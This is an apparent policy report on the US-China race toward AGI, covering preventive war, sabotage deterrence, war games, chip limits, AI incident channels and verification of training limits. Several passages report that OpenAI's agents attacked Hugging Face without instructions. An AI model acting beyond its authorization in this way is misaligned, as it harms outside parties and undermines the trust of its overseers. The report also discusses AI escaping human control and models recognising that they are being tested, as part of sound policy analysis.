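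Missile defense has similar problems. The other side can add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid missiles altogether, for example by smuggling small bombs into the country. Fearon notes that American missile defenses seem to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered underwater drone.

Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, but is quite secure against invasion because it has a few nuclear weapons. If he is right, a country that used AGI to become vastly richer still couldn't conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Alex Weisiger's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that AGI would probably bring real military advantages, but that they are uncertain and easy to exaggerate.

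The main reply to Fearon is that nobody knows what a superintelligence could do. Rendall and colleagues compare people who speculate about this to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon makes an exception for AI that could control people's minds, but he points out that if AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, no policy can protect against it. A leader deciding whether to attack would have to weigh the known harm of nuclear war against capabilities nobody can yet describe.

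AI could also make nuclear war more likely without defeating the deterrent. If it made one country's first strike somewhat more likely to succeed, the other might build more weapons or keep them ready to launch at shorter notice. Fearon worries mainly about a severe crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike. He doesn't expect leaders to plan a surprise attack just because the odds of success have improved.

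Automation could leave less time to correct a mistake in such a crisis. Rendall and colleagues warn that a government afraid of losing its weapons might let AI decide when to launch them, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. A government that lost contact with its missile bases might have only minutes to decide whether the cause was a technical fault, an enemy cyberattack or an AI system acting without orders. The last isn't purely theoretical, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

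A commentary from LawAI, a research institute, argues that nuclear deterrence matters more than AGI. If deterrence survives, the winner of the AGI race won't rule the world, and if it fails, the world is in grave danger whoever wins. This argument weakens the case for racing, but the danger of a preventive attack depends on what leaders believe. A government could still attack if it wrongly thought its nuclear weapons were about to become useless.

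### When would leaders choose to attack?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025), identifies the factors that affect the pressure for preventive war and applies them to three scenarios. It concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a country would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop another country from getting one.

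The numerical example suggests one reason for this. Suppose a country with a monopoly on AGI has an 80 percent chance of winning a war now, but expects only a 50 percent chance once its rival catches up. It is better off fighting now if its losses from the war would be less than 7 in the example's units. A country whose chance is falling from 50 to 20 percent is better off fighting now only if its losses would be less than 4. Both countries expect their chance of winning to fall by 30 percentage points, but the stronger one is more likely to win if it attacks now.

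If this is right, the United States may be as likely as China to start such a war, because it is currently ahead. But the early American nuclear monopoly is a reassuring case, since it ended without an attack on the Soviet Union.

Burdette and Demelash's conclusions are judgments based on theory and scenarios, since no country has ever had AGI. They assess AGI's political effects without trying to predict the technology itself. The newsletter Import AI discusses their paper under its other title, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. It draws the lesson that officials who understand how powerful AI could become may prepare for it better but may also have more reason to attack.

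Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that either country would attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction or doubt that an attack would end the other country's program, and training a model looks harmless compared with deploying missiles. It is hard to imagine a president risking a nuclear strike on New York to destroy a data center. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if it saw clear signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

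China might also prefer to let the United States go first. Mueller suggests that it could steal or copy American advances and then try to put them to better use. Many Chinese developers already learn from American models through distillation. If China did plan to copy American research, an attack would destroy what it hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a private company's AGI.

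The danger is greater if leaders believe they can keep an attack small. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a government might use hackers or conventional missiles against data centers and expect its rival not to respond with nuclear weapons. In the example, a government would be tempted to attack if it expected a limited attack to bring a loss of 1, even though a full war would bring a loss of 20. If there were a 20 percent chance that the attack would grow into a full war, the average loss would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.8, which is too high to justify attacking. The decision could depend on how well leaders judge the chance of escalation.

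### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of such attacks to prevent a race. They argue that neither country would have much reason to try to dominate the world through superintelligence if the other could sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hatz (2025) writes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that MAIM adapts the logic of mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war it couldn't survive.

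The attacks could escalate in steps. A government might begin by spying on a project, then secretly corrupt its training runs. If that failed, it could openly use hackers to attack the project's power or cooling systems, and finally bomb its data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that the leading AI powers already face this threat, because sabotaging an AI project is relatively easy.

#### Detecting a dangerous project

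A government would have to know what its rival was building before it could threaten the right project. Satellite photos can show a data center's cooling system, but not whether the algorithms running inside have improved. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher doubts that intelligence about AI progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage writes that outside observation alone probably can't show whether a data center is doing civilian or military work.

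Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect spies to fill much of this gap, because many people work on a frontier model. They also suggest that AI systems could inspect a project and report whether it broke agreed rules, without revealing its other secrets. But the inspections would need both governments' consent, and spies can be wrong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies wrongly judged that the country had chemical and biological weapons.

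#### Choosing a red line

The threat also needs a red line, a point past which a country will attack its rival. The RAND researcher sees no obvious one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang focus on AI that carries out AI research without human involvement, since this could lead to very rapid progress. But AI already does part of this work, and its share could rise gradually from a quarter to half to nearly all. One government might think its rival had crossed the line while the rival thought it was still well short.

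Supporters of the proposal can reply that a vague line may make a cautious government stay further away from it. That helps only if the government knows roughly where the line is and believes its rival will enforce it.

#### Hitting enough data centers

Hundreds of sites could contribute to a national AI program. The RAND researcher argues that neither country could hit hundreds of targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat of attack isn't credible. And if a developer kept copies of a model's parameters in several places, bombing the data center that trained it would delay further work but wouldn't destroy the model.

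*Superintelligence Strategy* replies that the attacker doesn't need to destroy everything. It can start with a cyberattack on one project, and it only has to stop that project from giving its owner lasting dominance. Developers also usually train a large model on chips that are close together, so a few sites may matter much more than the rest. This answer is good for a single large training run, but weaker if the final advance comes from many small experiments, which a developer could spread across the country.

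Rendall and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival's AI project. If they weren't, a government would have to choose between bombing a nuclear-armed country and letting the project continue. The rival might guess that the government would back down.

#### Cheap attacks and better defenses

Sabotage could be tempting even when it is unlikely to work. Mueller points out that some attacks on AI would cost very little. Suppose a cyberattack costs 0.1 and has a 5 percent chance of preventing a loss of 3. Its average benefit is 0.15, so it is worth trying unless the victim is likely to identify the attacker and retaliate. If both governments reason this way, they could end up constantly carrying out low-level sabotage, and one attack could do far more damage than its planners intended.

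Better defenses, such as the more resilient AI industry that Frelinger and Mueller recommend, would reduce that temptation but also weaken the threat that MAIM relies on. Protection is also expensive, as Mueller notes, because a government has to guard many sites in advance while an attacker can choose the weakest.

MAIM is therefore more convincing as a description of a danger than as a plan for avoiding it. Governments will probably spy on and try to disrupt AI projects that frighten them. But stable deterrence would require them to identify the dangerous project, agree roughly on what would trigger an attack, and carry out the attack without starting a larger war.

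### What happened in the simulation games?

Simulation games offer some evidence about how people behave under this pressure. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Usually, two teams represented the American and Chinese governments and two represented technology companies. They competed to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

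Each turn worked in roughly this way:

1. Every team chose up to two policy actions, such as signing a treaty or launching a cyberattack, and decided what AI research to pursue. It could keep these choices secret.
2. The person running the game worked out the results, taking into account each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber strength.
3. Successful research opened up more powerful technologies for the next turn.
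4. When a team finally built the most advanced AI, a roll of the dice usually helped decide whether it was safe.

In the races, the players often split into an American and a Chinese bloc. The losing side then used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Sometimes the players negotiated near the end, but they usually had too little time to agree on terms that satisfied both governments. Some players broke the agreements they did sign, which led to cyber or military conflict in the last minutes. Spying and theft of AI models were common throughout.

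Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that a government sometimes attacked because companies in the other country were neglecting safety, not only because it feared losing power. China did this more often, especially when two American companies were racing each other. A Chinese leader who expected an American system to escape human control would have a reason to attack it even if the United States had no plans to dominate China.

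The games seem to contradict Burdette and Demelash's judgment that war is unlikely. But real leaders would have to live with the consequences of an attack, while players lose nothing real when a simulated missile destroys Shanghai, and the game ends soon afterward. In terms of Fearon's problem, the discount factor in the last turn is close to zero because the players have almost no future left to protect.

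The study also has limits as evidence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report how many of the 43 games ended in an attack. The three people who ran the games also helped design them and write the paper. They completed written records for only 17 games, and they discussed their experiences with one another, so their impressions aren't independent. The rules assumed that AI would advance very quickly, and one purpose of the game was to make players more aware of catastrophic risks.

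Many players knew a lot about AI, but few groups were likely to resemble a real Chinese government. Twenty-one games were played in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China. The results are most useful for showing how an attack could begin, including over safety concerns, and how hard it is to negotiate once a race is nearly over. We can't use them to estimate how likely an attack is.

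### Do chip limits widen the power shift or prevent it?

American chip limits make China less likely to overtake the United States, so Washington has less reason to attack China. But the limits may also make Beijing expect to fall further behind, which would give it more reason to attack.

What matters in Fearon's theory is how much a country expects its position to change. The size of the current gap matters less. The table returns to the example, with an attack that costs 1 and three invented forecasts for Beijing:

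| Beijing's chance of winning now | Its chance next year | Value of fighting now | Most it can get by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 4 | 4.15 |
| 50% | 35% | 4 | 3.25 |
| 30% | 30% | 2 | 2.8 |

Beijing does better by waiting if it expects a small decline, but better by attacking if chip limits make that decline large. It also does better by waiting if it is already weak but doesn't expect to get weaker. A chip limit is therefore most dangerous while its effect is still growing. With nuclear-scale losses of 20, Beijing would do better by waiting in all three cases.

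The available evidence doesn't suggest a sudden decline, since the gap between the two countries' best released models has stayed fairly steady. The remote-access rule could widen that gap. Even if it has little effect on the gap, the rule could make Beijing more pessimistic about the future because it targets advanced models of every kind, not just military ones.

On the other hand, Chinese leaders may expect Huawei to catch up in the 2030s, which would give them a reason to wait rather than attack. But Washington would then expect to lose its advantage, and Burdette and Demelash consider an attack relatively more likely in that situation. Limits that delay China for a few years and then speed up its chip industry could reduce American fears at first and increase them later.

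Looser chip limits might make Beijing less likely to attack by giving it hope of winning the race. But a closer race would also leave neither country much time to spend on safety, the drawback that Katzke and Futerman describe.

The strongest argument that the limits reduce the risk of war is that they give Washington a peaceful way to slow a rival. A president worried about a Chinese AI project can refuse an export license instead of bombing a data center. China can also pressure the United States without force by withholding rare earths. Each government has less reason to attack as long as it believes these measures work.

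Chip limits can reduce the chance that a government faces a sudden shift in power, but they may not work well enough once the shift has begun. Refusing a license would do little to stop a model that was weeks from completion, because its developer would already have the chips. In the simulation games, disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI development but didn't stop it, and they made the world less stable.

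## Can the two governments reduce the danger while they compete?

The two governments can talk to each other even if they fear each other's AI. Since 2024, American and Chinese leaders have agreed that people should control nuclear launches and that the two governments should warn each other about AI incidents. American officials say the leaders have also agreed that people should take part in military decisions that involve AI. None of these agreements limits how powerful either country's AI can become.

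### What have they agreed?

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The pledge covers the decision, but not the AI systems that might inform it. A president could keep the final say and still launch because an automated warning system wrongly reported incoming missiles.

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Negotiators kept chip export controls out of those talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that on 24 September China's Commerce Ministry confirmed that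 the two governments had held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade talks.

Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue in November. The two governments described the result similarly but used different names for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), while *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, calls it artificial intelligence. The wording could matter in a binding agreement, because a government that took "super intelligence" to mean only AI far more capable than humans could argue that the agreement didn't apply to any existing system.

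The broadest promise came from the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November, but it is also the most poorly documented. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. No written statement from the meeting includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's version, in which Xi told Trump that they should "ensure that AI remains under human control". That is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't mention armed forces.

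Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. If one officer, working all 24 hours, had individually approved the 1,000 targets that Maven helped select in a day for the attack on Iran, he would have had about 86 seconds for each.

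The second dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News. By 4 December there was no public sign that it had taken place. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a preview by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed a more detailed agenda. Under it, the governments would define a "major risk" and settle which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what would happen to a government that failed to report one.

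### What have unofficial talks contributed?

A new idea raised in formal negotiations may look like an offer or a concession, so officials sometimes try it out first through "Track Two" talks. Think tanks and universities organize these private meetings for experts from both countries.

Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who took part in US-Chinese talks on military AI, told KPBS in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* that the 2024 nuclear pledge was possible only because of years of quiet discussion. Shanahan naturally values work he took part in, and the pledge required little of either government, since neither had said it wanted a machine to launch its missiles. The talks may have mattered more for finding wording that both militaries could accept.

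Sarah Beran, a China adviser in the Biden White House, describes a clearer case. China cut off military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then House speaker, visited Taiwan in 2022. American officials used unofficial meetings to suggest how the talks might resume, at what level and on which topics. They then raised these ideas in formal negotiations, and Biden and Xi agreed in 2023 to restart the talks.

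Unofficial talks on AI continued in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. Samm Sacks, who attended several, said participants shared a sense of vulnerability to AI. But Americans tend to focus on cyberattacks and loss of control, while the Chinese side thinks more about political stability and making its own hardware. Some participants told KPBS that the Trump administration takes less interest in the talks than earlier administrations did. That could limit what the talks achieve, because even a good agreement drafted by experts does little if no official wants to use it.

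### Do chip limits help or hurt an agreement?

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic can bring in outside evaluators on its own, but global cooperation depends on China.

If American developers worked at half their current speed for a year, they would make six months less progress, which would use up nearly all of their lead over China. If Chinese developers slowed by the same proportion, the lead would stay about the same.

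#### The case for leverage

Supporters of chip limits can argue that the limits make a slowdown safer. Each month the limits add to the American lead would let the United States work at half speed for two more months before China caught up. Aschenbrenner wanted a "healthy lead" for this reason, which may also explain why Amodei supports both tight chip limits and a slower pace.

Washington could also use the limits as a bargaining tool, offering to relax them if Beijing accepted restrictions on large training runs or threatening to tighten them if it refused.

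#### The case for trust

Xiao argues that the main obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust, which makes even a sincere proposal look like an attempt to gain an advantage. Chip limits give Beijing a specific reason for suspicion. Given their history, which Triolo describes, Chinese officials could easily see a treaty on compute as another way to slow China down.

Critics also argue that the limits push China to build a chip industry that the United States can neither control nor observe. An agreement would then have to cover factories that American officials knew little about.

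KPBS reports that a push by American AI companies for a global agreement to slow development was poorly received in China, which supports the critics. One likely reason for that reaction is that China would still be behind if both countries slowed down equally.

#### What happened in 2026

The timing of the talks suggests that chip limits did not ruin the chances of an agreement. Washington eased its policy on H200 sales in January, but the May talks ended with nothing signed. It issued the remote-access rule on 16 November, and three days later the two presidents reached their understanding on military AI, if Bessent's account is right.

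This shows that modest agreements can survive new chip limits, but not that tighter limits help. There were only a few meetings, and the hacking incidents at OpenAI in the summer gave both governments a new reason to want a warning system.

A more demanding agreement might fail. On 1 December China's Commerce Ministry said that recent American measures departed from the consensus between the two leaders, as World Journal's *美政府示警投資風險* reports. The ministry's examples included the remote-access rule and the proposed investment ban. Bessent's department helped write the rule and drafted the ban, and he also leads the American side in the AI talks. Chinese negotiators therefore have to discuss shared dangers with an official whose department is trying to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips.

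The leverage argument has little support from 2026 either. A restriction gives a government leverage only if the government is willing to trade it away, and Washington kept the export controls out of the September talks. It may not have had much to offer anyway, since Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders" from China for the H200. Blackwell chips or better chipmaking machines would be more tempting, but Washington is least willing to let China buy those.

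The US government hasn't used its lead to slow down, either. The pauses of the summer and autumn were the companies' own decisions, and Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

Kyle Chan of Brookings sees a more modest benefit in being ahead. He told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the US lead gives him "more leeway" to approve discussions with China (*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). If Chan is right, chip limits may make Washington more willing to talk even if they don't make Beijing more willing to compromise. He still considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

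### What would a pact on training runs have to verify?

Suppose the two governments agreed not to let anyone train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or about two months' work for 50,000 H100s. Each government would have to check several things about the other:

| What to check | Possible method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How many advanced chips the country has | Records of production, sales and imports | Smuggling and unreported production |
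| Whether it has hidden data centers | Electricity use and heat visible from above | Other large computers look similar |
| Whether chips are training a model or doing other work | Cloud companies' records and patterns of chip use | A developer could disguise its work |
| How much computation a run has used | Counters inside the chips | Today's counters aren't secure against tampering |
| Whether a developer has split up a run | Combined records from many sites and countries | Other governments would have to cooperate |

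#### Why start with chips?

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) assesses 20 ways to use hardware to monitor, verify or enforce rules. He gives three reasons why compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models: large training runs need buildings and power that outsiders can detect, governments can deny people access to chips, and anyone with the right records can count operations. A finished model is a file that someone can copy while the original stays in place, whereas a chip can be in only one place at a time. Only a few factories can make advanced chips.

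Larger training runs are harder to hide because they need more power. Training BLOOM, an open-weight model from 2022, drew about 150 kilowatts on average. An Nvidia H100 chip can draw 700 watts, so 50,000 of them could draw 35,000 kilowatts, over 200 times as much, before counting cooling and other equipment.

But the count would have to be very accurate. A run on 50,000 H100s would use less than 2 percent of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies own or rent. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggled chips differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for 26 such runs at once. A developer would still have to gather the chips in one place or connect them well enough to work together, which would give inspectors another chance to detect the run.

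#### What are the chips doing?

Knowing where the chips are wouldn't show how a developer was using them. Software can recognize AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. Ansari cites tests in which such software was 95 percent accurate, but nobody has systematically tested it against developers who try to disguise their work.

Software that detects forbidden training runs may not be reliable enough even if it is right 95 percent of the time. Suppose inspectors use it to check 1,000 computing jobs, of which 20 are forbidden training runs, and it is equally accurate for forbidden and permitted jobs. It would flag 19 of the 20 forbidden runs but also 49 permitted jobs, so over 70 percent of its alarms would be false. Inspectors would need access to the data centers to tell which alarms were real, and companies would worry about exposing their secrets.

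Counters inside the chips could measure a run more directly. The H100 already has some that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's basic software can get at them. Engineers have proposed two more secure designs:

- **Many small locks:** up to 10,000 tiny circuits spread across the chip would each track how much computation the owner may still do. They would take up less than 1 percent of an H100's area, but each would be physically exposed to tampering.
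- **One guard:** a separate processor in a sealed case would watch everything going into and out of the AI chip. It would be easier to protect, but the whole system would fail if someone broke into it.

Neither design is ready. One estimate that Ansari cites gives 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread widely enough. Counting from April 2026, when his paper came out, the chips would reach that point between late 2031 and early 2034. He argues that they don't need to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can tell if someone has tried to tamper with them. International nuclear inspections rely on the same principle.

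#### Would there still be time?

These methods are easiest to introduce while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, and Ansari warns that this period may end before the technology is ready. Chinese chips already provide about a third of China's compute, and counters built only into American chips would miss all of it. The best argument critics of chip limits have about verification is that the limits could increase that share by speeding up China's chip industry.

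Supporters of the limits can answer that Huawei's shortage of advanced memory will keep its output low for years, so the limits may preserve the time needed for an agreement. They may be right, but an agreement would need Beijing's consent either way. Beijing would have to allow counters in Chinese chips and trust the ones in American chips, which it might suspect of spying on the chips' owners or letting Washington switch the chips off.

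China would also have to inspect data centers in the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is. It would be unlikely to accept an agreement that let American inspectors into Chinese data centers but kept Chinese inspectors out of American ones.

A fixed limit would also become less effective over time. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given model every year, then in three years a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with an eighth of the computation. Distillation could reduce that further. The two governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and might disagree each time about how far.

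### Which steps work without trust?

A government can more easily promise something it would benefit from doing even if the other side cheated. Keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons is a good example, because a leader has reason to fear an accidental launch whatever the rival does. A limit on AI training runs is much harder to promise, because a country that kept to it while the other cheated could fall behind.

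#### Incident notices

An incident notice can help even if the government that receives it doubts the sender. Suppose Chinese engineers find American AI agents inside a power company's network, and officials put the chance of a deliberate attack at 30 percent. They think Washington would send a notice after 80 percent of accidents, but would falsely call an attack an accident only 10 percent of the time. If a notice arrives, the chance of an attack falls to about 5 percent. Details the engineers could check, such as when the agents broke in and how to shut them out, would make the notice more convincing.

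A warning channel could make silence more alarming. In the same example, the chance of an attack rises to about 66 percent if no warning arrives. But Washington can't warn Beijing about an incident it doesn't know about, and even OpenAI didn't realize at first that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A channel would therefore work better if governments could also use it to ask questions, and if AI companies had to report serious incidents to their own governments quickly.

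Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would now reassure the other after such an incident. The channel agreed in September could help, but its usefulness depends on details that neither government has published. As of mid-November, they still hadn't said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash. Too narrow a definition could leave out the next crisis, while too wide a definition could produce so many alerts that officials miss the important one.

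#### Shared definitions and exercises

Xiao suggests other small steps, such as agreeing on terms, comparing methods for safety tests, and running exercises in which an AI failure looks like an attack. The two governments could run the same exercise separately and compare their decisions afterward, without revealing their real war plans. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war, so exercises would also help to provide more.

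Comparing safety tests carries more risk, because a detailed test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain dangerous information. The governments could start by comparing methods for telling when a model recognizes that it is being tested. This would help each government keep control of its own systems and would reveal little about weapons.

#### Keeping the channel open in a crisis

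The AI dialogue depends on the trade talks, which Bessent and China's Vice Premier He Lifeng lead. This gives the dialogue powerful sponsors who already meet regularly. But if the trade truce collapsed, the dialogue could collapse too, as the military talks did after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Each government could reduce that risk by giving the incident channel its own permanent staff and promising to answer it during any dispute, including one over chips.
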